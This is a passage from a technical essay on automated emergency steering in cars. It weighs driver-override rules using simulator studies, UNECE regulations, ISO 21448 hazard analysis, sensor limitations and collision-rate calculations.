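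Husam Muslim and Makoto Itoh, also at Tsukuba, added a comparison with no assistance. In the second of three experiments they report in *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, 40 drivers, in four groups, each attempted four dangerous lane changes. The systems could detect every hazard.

| System | Collisions |
|---|---|
| None | 27 of 40 |
| Soft protection | 10 of 40 |
| Hard protection | 0 of 40 |
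| Adaptive: hard for a car in the blind spot, otherwise soft | 5 of 40 |

Drivers trusted the adaptive system significantly more than hard protection, although it let more of them crash. The adaptive rule makes sense because it refuses the driver's steering only when the other car is somewhere the driver cannot see. But the systems could detect every hazard, so the experiment could show only the benefits of refusing, not the harm.

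The follow-up shows more clearly when soft protection works. In *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers’ Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, Muslim and Itoh (2021) tested the same 42 drivers once a week for a month. They counted a crash whenever the time to collision fell below one second, so their crash figures include some near misses.

| Position of the other car | Type of protection | Without system | First session with system |
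|---|---|---|---|
| Partly visible through the front window | Soft, 5 N·m | 8 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Partly visible in the mirror | Soft, 7 N·m | 13 of 42 | 1 of 42 |
| Further back, approaching fast | Soft, 9.6 N·m, with slowing | 21 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| Blind spot | Hard | 35 of 42 | 9 of 42 |

Light resistance was enough when a glance would confirm the danger. The strongest resistance was much less effective when the other car looked far away, presumably because drivers checked, saw what seemed to be a safe gap and continued. Soft protection may therefore work mainly by prompting drivers to look again, and a one-second emergency leaves hardly any time for that. Hard protection did not prevent every crash either, because drivers still controlled the car's speed.

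By the fourth session, after training, drivers had no crashes in 168 dangerous lane changes, down from 77 without the system. The study had no untrained comparison group, and drivers met the same kinds of hazard every week, so we can't separate the effect of training from that of practice. Drivers' trust and acceptance rose in the third session but fell again in the fourth, even though there were no crashes.

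### When the system blocked the driver's escape

Muslim's first experiment is the closest to Inagaki's tanker case. The fullest account is a thesis summary under the name Alzamili (2020), *Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions*. Half of the 48 drivers had soft protection with a torque of 9.6 N·m. For the other half, the system took control of the road wheels and kept the car in its lane, so the driver controlled only the pedals.

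Each driver first met two hazards that the system could detect, each a vehicle in the blind spot. The drivers then met two that the system could not handle, though they did not know this. In one, a fast car came up from behind in the next lane. In the other, the driver pulled out to pass a slow car, and the system intervened because of a motorcycle in the blind spot. The car ahead then stopped suddenly. The driver could see this, but the system could not detect it, and braking alone would almost certainly not prevent a collision.

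| Collisions | Soft protection | Hard protection |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable hazard: with a vehicle in the next lane | 6 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Detectable hazard: with the car ahead | 1 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Undetectable hazard: with a vehicle in the next lane | 23 of 48 | 20 of 48 |
| Undetectable hazard: with the car ahead | 9 of 48 | 20 of 48 |

Hard protection prevented every side collision that the system was designed for. When it faced hazards it was not designed for, more than twice as many drivers hit the car ahead. The true difference may be larger, because each row combines two scenarios and only one included the sudden stop. Each driver met that scenario once, so if all 20 collisions under hard protection happened in it, 20 of the 24 drivers in that group crashed.

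Drivers also braked later under hard protection, and they turned the wheel further when the system could not handle the hazard. Alzamili attributes the late braking to drivers being distracted when the car no longer followed the wheel. The larger steering angles are consistent with Inagaki's description of a confused driver who keeps turning. Refusing the drivers' steering may therefore have also impaired their braking, the only control they had left.

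The system had correctly identified the motorcycle as a danger. Some drivers with soft protection may have avoided the stopping car only by hitting the motorcyclist. The published counts cannot rule this out because they do not separate the two scenarios. They do show that a system can identify one hazard correctly and still prevent the driver from avoiding another.

### Does the suppression clause make sense?

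The suppression clause for an ALKS permits this kind of refusal because it depends only on the collision risk that the driver's input would create, not on what the driver is trying to avoid. The clause also sets no time limit on the suppression.

A reasonable defence of letting an ALKS refuse the driver's steering is that it has to sense much more than the system in Muslim's experiment. UNECE requires it to sense the full width of its own lane and both neighbouring lanes, as far ahead as its declared range, which must be at least 60 m for a maximum speed of 80 km/h. It should therefore normally detect a car stopping ahead. It must also avoid a collision whenever it can do so safely without causing another. A system that has detected both hazards can compare them, and it may do so faster than the driver.

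The defence fails when the system has not detected the object. In the running example, requiring the system to compare the two collisions would change nothing, because it would calculate no risk from continuing the swerve. The only sign of the second hazard is the driver's steering, which the clause lets the system ignore.

Three changes would reduce the harm without giving up the clause's purpose:

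- The system could pass on as much of the input as still clears the detected hazard, and refuse only the rest. The clause already allows an input to be reduced instead of fully suppressed. With the 0.15 m margin assumed earlier, however, this would give the driver in the example very little room.
- Suppression could end after a fixed time, or when the driver keeps steering the same way.
- The car could always accept harder braking, even while it refuses steering, because braking helps against both a detected and an undetected obstacle.

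### Four combinations of what the driver and system know

The right rule depends on who knows about the hazard that should decide the car's path.

| | Driver sees the hazard | Driver does not see it |
|---|---|---|
| **System detects it** | Let the driver override, against some resistance | Refuse the input |
| **System does not detect it** | Let the driver override, with little resistance | Neither rule helps; slow down |

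If the driver and the system both detect the hazard, they will usually steer the same way, so the rule for whose steering prevails seldom matters. They may still steer toward different sides of the hazard, or the driver may judge one collision less harmful than another. Some steering resistance is useful in these cases because it damps a startled driver's jerk of the wheel but still leaves the choice to the driver.

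Refusing the driver's steering works best when only the system has detected the hazard. In Muslim's first experiment, hard protection prevented every side collision when the hazard was in the driver's blind spot. A driver looking at a screen is similarly unaware of the hazard, at least until they look up.

Letting the driver override works best when only the driver sees the hazard. Drivers who are allowed to override do not always succeed, though. With soft protection, there were still nine collisions with the car ahead in scenarios where the automation could not detect the hazard. Lower steering resistance might have helped some of those drivers.

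If neither the driver nor the system knows about a hazard, any conflict over the wheel is about something else, and who wins affects only by chance whether the car avoids the hazard. A lower speed and a smaller swerve reduce the harm whether or not the driver can override the system.

The system cannot tell which case it is in. An object it has missed leaves no trace in its data, so the data are the same in both cells of the bottom row. The system can, however, estimate what the driver is able to see. A car that monitors the driver's gaze could refuse the driver's steering only when the driver is looking away from the road or steering towards something they cannot see. Gaze is an imperfect guide, because a driver can look straight at an object and fail to notice it, but it helps to estimate whether the driver has seen something the system missed.

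### How error rates change the answer

The choice between allowing and refusing the driver's override can be calculated by counting only drivers who steer against the system, since both rules give the same result for everyone else. The rates below are assumptions to show the method, and no study measured them.

Suppose an automated system makes 1,000 emergency swerves. In 10 of them, an object the system missed lies in the escape path, and half of the drivers see it and steer against the swerve. In the other 990, the swerve is correct, but one driver in five still steers against it. Drivers would make 5 justified corrections and 198 mistaken ones.

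Suppose that when a driver's correction is mistaken, the car collides 50% of the time if it obeys and 5% of the time if it refuses. When the correction is justified, the car collides 50% of the time if it obeys, because many corrections come too late, and 90% of the time if it refuses.

| Expected collisions | Override | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| From 198 mistaken corrections | 99.0 | 9.9 |
| From 5 justified corrections | 2.5 | 4.5 |
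| Total | 101.5 | 14.4 |

Refusal wins easily on these figures. To find the break-even point, let B be the reduction in collision risk from refusing a mistaken correction, here 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. Let C be the increase from refusing a justified one, here 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. If a share e of all the corrections are justified, the rules lead to equal numbers of collisions when (1 − e) × B = e × C, so:

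break-even share e = B / (B + C) = 0.45 / 0.85 = 53%

Refusing drivers' steering corrections leads to fewer collisions as long as less than 53% of those corrections are justified. Because this is a share of corrections, not of all swerves, most corrections could be justified even if the system misses an obstacle in only 1% of swerves, provided drivers rarely steer against it without good reason.

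The next table gives the share of swerves involving an undetected object at which the two rules break even, with the other assumptions unchanged. The last column counts each extra collision caused by refusal as ten, for readers who think overruling a driver who was right is much worse than obeying one who was wrong.

| Drivers who wrongly oppose a correct swerve | Break-even, all collisions equal | Break-even, collisions caused by refusal count tenfold |
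|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 31% | 4.3% |
| 1 in 20 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 200 | 1.1% | 0.1% |

The case for refusal therefore depends mainly on how often drivers wrongly resist a correct swerve. If software could filter out most of the bracing, most of the remaining corrections would be deliberate, and the case for allowing override would be much stronger.

In Muslim's experiment, hard protection led to 4 fewer collisions per 48 events when the hazard was detectable (B = 4) and 8 more when it was not (C = 8), counting both kinds of collision. As a rough check, these counts put the break-even point where a third of the dangerous lane changes involve an undetectable hazard. The Michigan comparison of stiff and soft steering put it at about a quarter. The groups were small and the tasks differed, so the agreement is partly luck, but in both experiments the firmer design would lead to fewer collisions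 unless the system was wrong quite often.

### Panicking drivers and confident systems

The strongest practical objection to letting drivers override the system is that startled people steer badly. Most drivers in the simulator study by Fricke and colleagues resisted their first automatic swerve. On this view, they were acting on reflex, so a rule meant to protect the driver's judgement would protect that reflex instead.

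A system can be completely confident and still wrong, because an object it fails to detect does not lower its confidence. Inagaki and Sheridan add that engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed dangers, and that no single alarm threshold suits every driver. A system tuned to favor false alarms will sometimes classify a safe move as dangerous.

Both claims can be true because they concern different quantities. The startle studies estimate how often drivers oppose a correct swerve, but they reveal little about how often drivers steer correctly when they have seen an object the system missed. Automatic steering may also still help when drivers resist it. Suzuki, Wakasugi and colleagues (2024) studied how such a system interferes with the driver's own steering and found that more collisions were avoided with it than without it.

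Inagaki's distinction between unintended and deliberate actions could narrow the dispute. Clamping both hands on the wheel is like pressing the wrong pedal, because the driver has not chosen a direction. This is a further reason to make the wheel easier to turn only for a driver who keeps turning it one way.

Timing also helps decide when the system may refuse the driver's steering. Unassisted drivers needed 0.57 s to steer around the falling box, so opposition in the first 0.2 s of a swerve is unlikely to be a considered response to it. Refusing that input would do little harm, unless the driver had already seen the object and was steering away from it when the system acted. Refusing input for half a second would do far more harm, because in the running example it leaves only 0.39 s before the car reaches the stopped vehicle. An ESF is not allowed to refuse a deliberate input even for 0.2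 s, so its designer has to rely on light damping.

### Why the comparison with aircraft is limited

Hard and soft protection come from aviation. Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners have hard protection, which normally prevents the pilot from exceeding set limits on bank angle, load and angle of attack. The Boeing 777 has soft protection, which makes the controls heavier near the limits but lets a pilot who pulls hard enough exceed them. Both approaches have long safety records in aircraft, but they may not suit a car.

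But these limits concern the state of the aircraft, which its own instruments measure. Too steep an angle of attack will stall the wing whatever the surroundings. The closest equivalent in a car is electronic stability control, which works within the grip of the tyres. A system that stops the driver from steering towards an obstacle depends on a map of the car's surroundings, and an obstacle missing from that map is much harder to notice.

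Pilots and drivers differ too. Muslim and Itoh point out that highly trained pilots can form an accurate picture of how their automation behaves, while drivers may struggle with a system whose authority changes. A soft limit also assumes that the person has time to feel the resistance, understand it and decide to push through. Pilots often have that time, but a driver with one second to act may use all of it working out why the wheel is heavy.

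### Who answers for a refused input

Someone who had no power to change an outcome should not be blamed for it. Inagaki and Sheridan go further and argue that it may be unwise to blame an operator who had full authority but too little time to use it. A driver whose steering the car refused had neither the authority nor enough time, so moral responsibility for the refusal falls on those who designed and approved the rule. The driver may still answer for earlier conduct, such as speeding.

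Legal responsibility can be assigned differently. In many countries, the injured person first claims on the car's insurance, and the insurer may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* warns that decoupling the driver from the steering raises liability issues, especially if the system activates by mistake and the driver could otherwise have avoided the collision.

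For an ALKS, the manufacturer can cite the suppression clause, but UNECE also forbids the active system to cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The manufacturer might argue that nobody could have foreseen the object in the escape path. The refused steering input would count against that argument, because it suggests that the driver had seen the object. Approval under the regulation would help the manufacturer's case but might not settle a claim for damages.

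Even if the rule was badly designed, the refusal did not cause the collision if the driver's correction came too late to change the outcome. If the refusal prevented a worse collision, the manufacturer has a good defence, but it will need a record of the hazard the system detected and the steering input it refused.

A system that always yields to the driver's steering shifts much of this legal risk back to the driver. A driver who overrides a correct swerve and hits the stopped vehicle appears to have chosen that result, even if the steering was a reflex. Manufacturers may therefore have a legal reason to let drivers override the system even where refusing would lead to fewer collisions. Regulators should consider this motive when a company presents driver authority purely as a safety feature.

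Responsibility is hardest to assign when the system partly refuses the driver's steering. If the car follows half of the driver's correction, it may take a path that neither the driver nor the system chose, and hit something that either one alone would have avoided. A manufacturer that blends the two inputs should expect to be held responsible for the result, since the driver cannot know in advance how much of a correction will reach the wheels.

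## Designing for obstacles the sensors miss

Drivers need to override emergency steering more often when its sensors miss more obstacles in the escape path. Better sensing reduces these misses, but no sensor detects everything, so designers also need manoeuvres that limit harm when the car's map of its surroundings is wrong.

### How an obstacle goes missing

An obstacle can be absent from the map for five main reasons:

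- It is beyond the sensors' range or outside their field of view.
- Another object hides it.
- It looks unlike anything in the training data of the recognition software, as a mattress or an overturned trailer might.
- The sensor picks up a signal from it, but the software dismisses the signal as clutter, meaning stray reflections or noise.
- The software confirms it too late.

Sensor range is seldom a problem ahead of the car. In the running example, the S-shaped swerve takes 28 m and a full stop afterwards would take another 31 m, so the sensors have to cover about 60 m of road. Most car sensors reach further than that in good weather. Range matters more behind the car, where a faster vehicle may be approaching in the next lane.

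Hidden objects are a bigger concern, because the stopped vehicle blocks the view. Suppose it is 1.85 m wide and 20 m ahead, and the camera sits on the car's centreline. At 40 m, the stopped vehicle hides everything within 1.85 m of that line. The centre of the escape path is 2 m to the side and its near edge is about 1.1 m from the line, so the camera cannot see about 0.8 m of the path's width.

A driver whose eyes are 0.4 m to the left of the camera sees 0.4 m more of the path at that distance if the car swerves left, and 0.4 m less if it swerves right. So the driver and the car can see different things even if the software is perfect.

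Software can be late to confirm a new object because it usually waits for several consistent readings, in case a single reading is noise. If the sensor takes ten readings a second and the software needs five, confirmation takes about half a second. At 80 km/h the car covers 11 m in that time, more than half the distance between the start of the swerve and the stopped vehicle.

### What cameras, radar and lidar each miss

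A camera records only light, so software must infer what an object is and how far away it is. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) shows that recognition can fail in a way few drivers would expect. The institute, which American insurers fund, dressed a dummy in various clothing and had it cross a track at night in front of three 2023 models. The cars were travelling at 25 mph (40 km/h), according to Safety+Health's *Some automatic braking tech may not recognize hi-vis clothing, IIHS says*, and two hit the dummy in most runs.

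The tests measured whole systems, so they do not prove that the cameras were at fault, though reflective strips do change how a person looks in an image. The result matters for overriding because reflective clothing makes a person easier for the driver to see.

Newer systems are better at night but still unreliable. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that in tests by the American motoring organisation AAA, cars avoided none of the night-time collisions with pedestrians in 2019 and 60% in 2025. High-visibility clothing improved avoidance in some cases but led to a complete loss of detection in others.

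Software can also lose track of a visible obstacle. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) classifies 12 simulated collisions that automatic braking failed to prevent. In one, a jump in the estimated distance reset the software's record of the obstacle, and the car braked only about 0.5 s before impact. In another type, the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead stuck at about 4.4 m, so the software calculated no closing speed. The designers suspect, but have not confirmed, that the car's own bonnet hid the other vehicle's wheels.

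Small objects can disappear when the software combines sensor data. Many systems convert the readings into a grid that represents the road from above. *TruckDrive* (2026), which presents a dataset of long-range motorway driving, warns that a grid covering a large area must use coarse cells, which erase small debris and lost cargo.

**Radar** measures distance and closing speed directly and works in the dark, but it locates objects less precisely, especially in height. A parked vehicle, a manhole cover and a bridge all approach a moving car at the car's own speed. A car that treated every such reflection as an obstacle would brake constantly, so designers filter many of them out. The filtering may also remove the reflection from a fallen load in the escape path.

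Radar can miss large objects too. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Infrastructure-Based Radar System for Highway Traffic Monitoring* (2026), a radar overlooking a road detected 56.8% of the vehicles, and 78.3% of its detections matched a real vehicle. Larger vehicles hid smaller ones, and some vehicles close to the radar fell outside its main beam. These rates do not apply to car radar, which points along the road rather than down at it. A detection also counted as a miss if it overlapped too little with the real vehicle, which can happen because radar estimates a vehicle's size poorly. But car radar can also miss vehicles that are hidden behind larger ones or outside its main beam.

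Adding a second sensor doesn't help much if both perform poorly in the same conditions. Beyond 100 m, for example, radar returns are sparse and objects look small to a camera. *Horizon3D* (2026), a system that combines radar and cameras, is designed for those distances.

**Lidar** times the reflections of laser pulses, so it gives accurate distances by day and night. Rain, fog and snow scatter the pulses, which creates false points and shortens the range (*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, 2026). Software that removes the false points may also remove the few real points that a thin object returns.

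Conventional lidar also must compare successive scans to work out how fast something is moving. *AevaScenes* (2026), a dataset apparently from the lidar maker Aeva, uses lidar that measures each point's speed in a single scan. This could shorten the time needed to confirm an obstacle, but it measures only speed towards or away from the sensor, so it helps less with a pedestrian who steps sideways into the path.

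When a car has several sensors, the designer must decide how many have to detect an object before the software treats it as real. Suppose two sensors each miss 5% of obstacles, independently of each other. If the software requires both to report an object, it misses 9.8% of obstacles. If it accepts a report from either one, it misses only 0.25%, but it also accepts every false alarm from both. The 0.25% is optimistic because an object hidden from one sensor is often hidden from the other. An emergency system can use both rules, requiring two sensors to detect an obstacle ahead before it swerves but rejecting an escape path if either sensor reports an object there. A false alarm from one sensor can then prevent a swerve by making the escape path look blocked, but it cannot start one.

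### "No object detected" and "space confirmed free"

A list of detected objects does not show that the road between them is clear. Each part of the road is in one of three states:

- Occupied: a sensor has detected something there.
- Free: a sensor has observed the space and found nothing in it.
- Unobserved: no sensor has useful information about it.

A planner that checks its path only against known objects treats unobserved space as free. The TNO and Renault design keeps the path within driveable space, which avoids this problem only if the car has measured that space correctly.

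Each sensor confirms free space differently. A lidar pulse that reflects off the road 40 m away shows that nothing blocked its path, but a pulse that never returns shows little. A camera can confirm free space if software recognises the surface as road. An absence of radar reflections is weak evidence, because some materials reflect radar poorly and the filters may have removed reflections from a real object.

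Even a space confirmed as free can contain an obstacle that fits between the sensor's measurements. If a lidar's beams are 2 degrees apart vertically, they are 0.7 m apart at 20 m, so an object 0.6 m high can fit between them, at least until the car gets closer. A designer should therefore state the smallest object that "free" rules out at each distance.

Confirmation that an area is free also goes out of date. A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h covers 1.4 m in a second, so the edges of the area become uncertain within the duration of one swerve. Engineers handle this with reachability analysis, which calculates everywhere a hidden road user could have reached by a given moment. *Share the Unseen* (2024) uses it to maintain collision-avoidance guarantees when something blocks the view, and has connected vehicles share what they can see so that fewer areas remain hidden. The paper also notes that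 overcautious driving impedes traffic and can reduce safety.

### Hazard analysis under ISO 21448

The usual safety standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a software error. In the running example, the sensors and software work as designed, but the design is not good enough for the situation. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of harm. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), and it also covers misuse that a designer could foresee, such as a driver looking away.

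The analysis starts with a hazard, a behaviour of the car that could cause harm. The designer then looks for triggering conditions, which are circumstances in traffic that expose a weakness in the design and so set off the behaviour. Next, the designer asks whether the people involved could still avoid harm. If the remaining risk is too high, the designer changes the function or restricts where it operates, and repeats the analysis.

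Applied to the running example and some variations on it, the result could look like this:

| Hazard | Triggering condition | Likely driver response | Design measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car steers into a fallen load | Load unlike the training data, or its radar return dismissed as clutter | Sees it and steers away, perhaps too late | Accept only confirmed free road; brake during the swerve |
| Car steers into a pedestrian beyond the stopped vehicle | Stopped vehicle hides the pedestrian | Sees the pedestrian little sooner than the car does | Treat hidden space as occupied; slow down earlier |
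| Car cuts in front of an overtaking motorcycle | Motorcycle beyond the rear range, or dirt on the sensor | Looking ahead, so does not resist | Sense to the rear; stay within the lane |
| Car detects the object only during the swerve | Software needs several readings | May already be steering against the swerve | Re-plan; use the driver's steering as evidence |
| Car refuses a justified correction | Map shows clear road where the object is | Pushes harder or keeps turning | Limit how long the car may refuse |

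Drivers can hardly prevent the hazards in the second and third rows, so the design has to control them without the driver's help. For those rows, "driver overrides" is not an adequate entry in the third column.

ISO 21448 also divides situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Analysis deals with the known hazardous situations, but the unknown ones can be found only through testing and use. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of swerves have an undetected object in the path, a manufacturer needs about 300 representative swerves with no such object. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000. Few test fleets will have that many real emergencies. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from simulation and from recorded driving in which the system calculates a swerve but does not steer, and these help only if they include objects that the designers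 didn't think of.

### What the UN rules require the sensors to cover

UNECE requires an Emergency Steering Function (ESF) to have means of monitoring the road "in line with the specified use case". The manufacturer has to show the technical service what it has fitted for this purpose. The 2018 text sets no minimum range, field of view or object size, and does not mention unobserved space.

The same regulation is much more specific about lane changes that the driver requests with the indicator. The system must detect vehicles approaching from behind in the next lane at 55 m or more, which testers check with a motorcycle. It must detect when dirt, ice or snow has blocked a sensor, and must not change lanes while the sensor is blocked. Each time the car is started, the system may not change lanes until it has detected a moving object beyond its declared range. A company that buys or specifies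 an ESF could copy these three requirements into its contract. The law may not require them of ESFs for a long time, since GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025) lists three aims for a proposed 05 series of the regulation, and emergency steering is not among them.

An automated lane keeping system (ALKS) must cover its own lane and the lanes on either side. It must also detect weather that shortens its sensing range and compensate, for example by slowing down. UNECE also states that a single perception malfunction without a failure "should not induce hazardous event", which is close to the concern of ISO 21448. The manufacturer must demonstrate how the design achieves this, and an investigator should ask for the document that does so if an ALKS has steered into something it missed.

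For ordinary lane changes, the regulation explicitly provides for a vehicle that the sensors cannot see. If the ALKS detects nothing approaching in the target lane, it must assume that a vehicle is at the very edge of its actual rear detection range. The assumed speed is the speed limit plus 30 km/h, or 160 km/h if that is lower. This imaginary vehicle must be able to keep a gap of one second while braking at no more than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 s after the ALKS begins to cross the marking. The range needed is therefore:

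rear range = 0.4 × Δv + Δv² / (2 × 3) + 1 × v

Here v is the speed of the car and Δv is how much faster the other vehicle is travelling, both in metres per second. For a car at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) and an assumed approach speed of 160 km/h (44.4 m/s), Δv is 16.7 m/s:

6.7 m + 46.3 m + 27.8 m = about 81 m

A system that can see only 60 m to the rear is not allowed to make this lane change, even if the lane is empty. A slower car needs more range because the other vehicle is gaining on it faster. If the car is travelling at 80 km/h and the other vehicle's speed is unchanged, the formula gives 113 m.

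### When an ALKS may cross a lane marking to evade

UNECE sets separate conditions for an evasive lane crossing, in which an ALKS crosses a marking during an emergency manoeuvre:

- The system must aim to avoid the crossing if the danger was already within its declared detection range before it became imminent.
- Crossing must be at least as safe as braking, for the occupants and for other road users.
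- The system must have enough information about the front, side and rear to judge the crossing.
- It must not cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in its predicted path.
- It must not force a vehicle in the other lane to brake "unmanageably".

The regulation gives no figure for "unmanageably" and does not repeat the assumption about an unseen vehicle at the edge of the rear range. These omissions can make a large difference. Suppose the car is travelling at 100 km/h and its rear sensors reach 50 m. A vehicle approaching at 160 km/h from just beyond that range would have to brake at 8.9 m/s², close to an emergency stop, to keep a one-second gap. Merely avoiding contact would take 3.2 m/s², or 5.6 m/s² if its driver reacts in 1.5 s instead of 0.4 s. A manufacturer could argue that either of these lower rates is manageable.

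Some leniency is reasonable in an emergency because staying in the lane may also cause a crash. But the requirement for sufficient information should at least prevent a system from treating an unobserved lane as empty. A careful designer would apply the unseen-vehicle assumption in emergencies too, choose a higher permitted deceleration, and record why.

Cars can break a distance rule on the road even when the rule is clear. In *Beyond the Proving Ground*, Cellina, Kriston and colleagues (2026) tested a production car's driver-requested lane changes on a French motorway for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They requested 27 lane changes while a second car approached from behind in the next lane. The test car completed 18 and suppressed nine. In six of the 18, the second car was closer than the No. 79 limit, and in three of those six the shortfall was larger than measurement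 error could explain.

None of the six felt dangerous to the testers, because the two cars were travelling at similar speeds. Cellina and colleagues point out that approval requires only one such test, on a proving ground and below 100 km/h. They tested only one car model, but if a planned lane change can break a numerical limit unnoticed, an emergency rule with no numerical limit will be even harder to check.

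### Design measures and what they cost

**Sensing the whole escape path.** A turning car sweeps an area wider than its body, and its front and rear corners follow different lines. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) therefore computes the full area the body will cover and checks the lidar points inside it. The simulation tests used a cylinder 0.6 m high on the outer edge of the path, speeds up to 30 km/h, and curves as tight as 6 m in radius. A motorway swerve is faster but much less tight, so the method would need new tests at higher speeds.

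Checking a wider area causes more false alarms. Several of the collisions in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* happened because the obstacle stayed outside the 1.3 m corridor the software monitored. Extending the corridor to 2 m on each side would have revealed most of these obstacles earlier, but it also made the car brake for things not in its way.

Radio messages between vehicles can reveal some obstacles the sensors miss. Zimmermann, Mönnich and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations*, simulated crashes from a German accident database. The simulated car braked partially when it received a message from an approaching vehicle, then fully when its own sensors detected the danger. They found a large benefit over sensors alone. However, a fallen load sends no messages, nor do most pedestrians and older cars.

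**Treating unobserved space as occupied** removes the assumption that causes the problem, but it also prevents many correct swerves. In the running example, the stopped vehicle hides part of the escape path beyond it, so a strict rule would forbid a swerve through the hidden strip. If the system detects the conflict only 20 m from the vehicle, braking alone leads to an impact at 48 km/h. A strict rule therefore works only if the system checks the escape path at least 31 m from the vehicle, early enough to brake instead.

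A less strict version gives unobserved space a penalty that depends on what could plausibly be there. The planner accepts a small hidden strip on a motorway but not beside a parked bus. This allows some interventions that the strict version would rule out, but the designer has to justify the penalty with data on how often hidden spaces are occupied.

The car can brake while it swerves. Suppose the tyres can provide 8 m/s² in total and the swerve uses 5 m/s² sideways. By Pythagoras, √(8² − 5²) or 6.2 m/s² is left for braking. Over the 20 m to the stopped vehicle, the car then slows from 80 to 56 km/h, which halves its energy in any collision. Covering that distance takes 1.06 s instead of 0.90 s, which gives the driver another 0.16 s.

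The drawback is that the tyres have no grip in reserve. If the road is more slippery than the system estimates, the car may slide. A driver who tries to steer more sharply will get little response until the braking eases. Braking also brings following traffic closer, which makes a move into the next lane more dangerous.

**Staying within the lane.** The car's own lane is the part of the road least likely to contain an obstacle the sensors have missed, because they have usually been observing it for several seconds. A car 1.85 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has about 0.8 m of room on each side, which is enough to avoid a cyclist at the edge or a parked car that juts out. The law already limits an ESF to manoeuvres of roughly this size, but an ALKS designer has to weigh the lower risk of staying in the lane against the crashes that only a larger swerve could prevent.

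**Re-planning during the manoeuvre.** An object the sensors missed may become visible as the car passes the stopped vehicle. CARIAD's system reads its sensors every 0.02 s, so in principle it can react almost at once. But if the software waits for five consistent readings from a sensor that delivers ten a second, most of the swerve is over before it confirms the object. Accepting a single reading is faster, but one false reading could turn a good swerve into a skid. A reasonable compromise is to brake harder at the first sign of an object and change direction only after confirmation. The planner should also keep a second path ready throughout, though this leaves less room and grip for the first.

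### Reading the driver's resistance as evidence

A driver who steers against the swerve may have seen something that the sensors missed. The more often drivers resist for other reasons, the weaker this evidence is. At the rates assumed earlier for the refusal rules, 1,000 swerves produce 5 justified corrections and 198 mistaken ones. A driver's resistance therefore raises the probability of an undetected object from 1% to 5/203, or about 2.5%.

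That is too little evidence to justify abandoning the swerve, but it could justify a smaller response, such as braking harder or rechecking weak signals that the software had filtered out. If a radar return comes from the area the driver is steering away from, the two together are stronger evidence of an obstacle than either alone.

Filtering out startled bracing would make steering against the swerve a much stronger sign that the driver has seen an object the sensors missed. If only 1 driver in 200 turned the wheel steadily against a correct swerve, and drivers who had seen an object still did so as often as before, about half of all such corrections would be justified. The system would then have good reason to reduce its steering torque and follow the driver. The filtering would add a delay, as DLR's 22-degree threshold does.

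Researchers in France have built steering assistance that takes account of the driver's torque in this way, though for lane keeping and not for emergency swerves. In *Automation-driver cooperative driving in presence of undetected obstacles*, Soualmi, Sentouh and colleagues (2014) let the driver steer around an undetected obstacle without switching the automation off. Their controller included a model of the driver so that it could allow for conflicts between the driver's aims and lane keeping. In computer simulations and driving-simulator tests, it cooperated better with the driver than a simple lane-keeping controller did and gave the driver more authority. The tests appear to have involved a single driver, so they show that the approach can work but provide little evidence of how most people would manage.

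Related work by the same group suggests how much effort this might save. In *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicle*, by Sentouh, Popieul and colleagues (2014), the driver of a simulated car took hold of the wheel to avoid three obstacles while the automation kept steering. The researchers multiplied together the driver's torque, the motor's torque and the speed at which the wheel turned, then added up the results over time. The negative total, which represented interference, fell in size from 20 to 9 when the controller included a driver model, and the ratio of negative to positive fell from 1.3 to 0.7.

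As printed, the measure changes sign with the direction the wheel turns, so it can register interference when two torques act in the same direction. Sentouh and colleagues say the method needs tests with more people. The project covered automation below 50 km/h, where the driver has more time than in the running example.

All these designs rely on the driver to notice the obstacle and respond well, and automatic steering can make that less likely. In *Obstacle avoidance under automated steering*, 18 people drove a simulator whose automatic steering followed the road but could not detect obstacles. When an unexpected obstacle appeared, they steered around it less effectively than when they had been steering themselves.

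Drivers also looked further ahead when the automation was steering, which could help them spot a distant hazard but may deprive them of the nearer view they need to steer around it. The researchers attribute the poorer avoidance partly to this change and partly to the time it takes to resume steering. *Human-machine cooperation in car driving for lateral safety* describes a similar difficulty on a test track, where drivers struggled to return to manual control in places the automatic steering could not handle. Its researchers suspected that the drivers had become complacent.

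Drivers can notice obstacles that the car's sensors miss, but they are not an independent check, because the automation changes where they look and how quickly they act. A designer who relies on drivers for this needs to measure how well they notice such obstacles after a long period with the system on, rather than in ordinary manual driving.

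## Testing whether drivers can override

A test of whether drivers can override emergency steering has to put them in a situation where the car swerves to avoid one danger and only the driver can see another. The UN approval tests and Euro NCAP's 2022 assessment check that the steering works but don't create this situation, so a car can pass them even if hardly any driver could correct a bad swerve. To find out whether drivers could, a manufacturer has to design its own tests.

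### What the approval tests check

When OICA proposed rules for an Emergency Steering Function (ESF) in September 2016, the UN working party supported the idea but noted that there were no objective tests of whether such systems operate safely, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal of provisions for an Emergency Steering Function (ESF)*. The tests that UNECE later added to Regulation No. 79 present the car with four situations:

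- Another vehicle in the next lane and the test car move closer together until the ESF steers.
- The test car starts to change lanes while another vehicle is in the way.
- The test car approaches an object that it could pass without leaving its lane.
- The test car approaches a harmless plastic sheet, and the ESF must not react.

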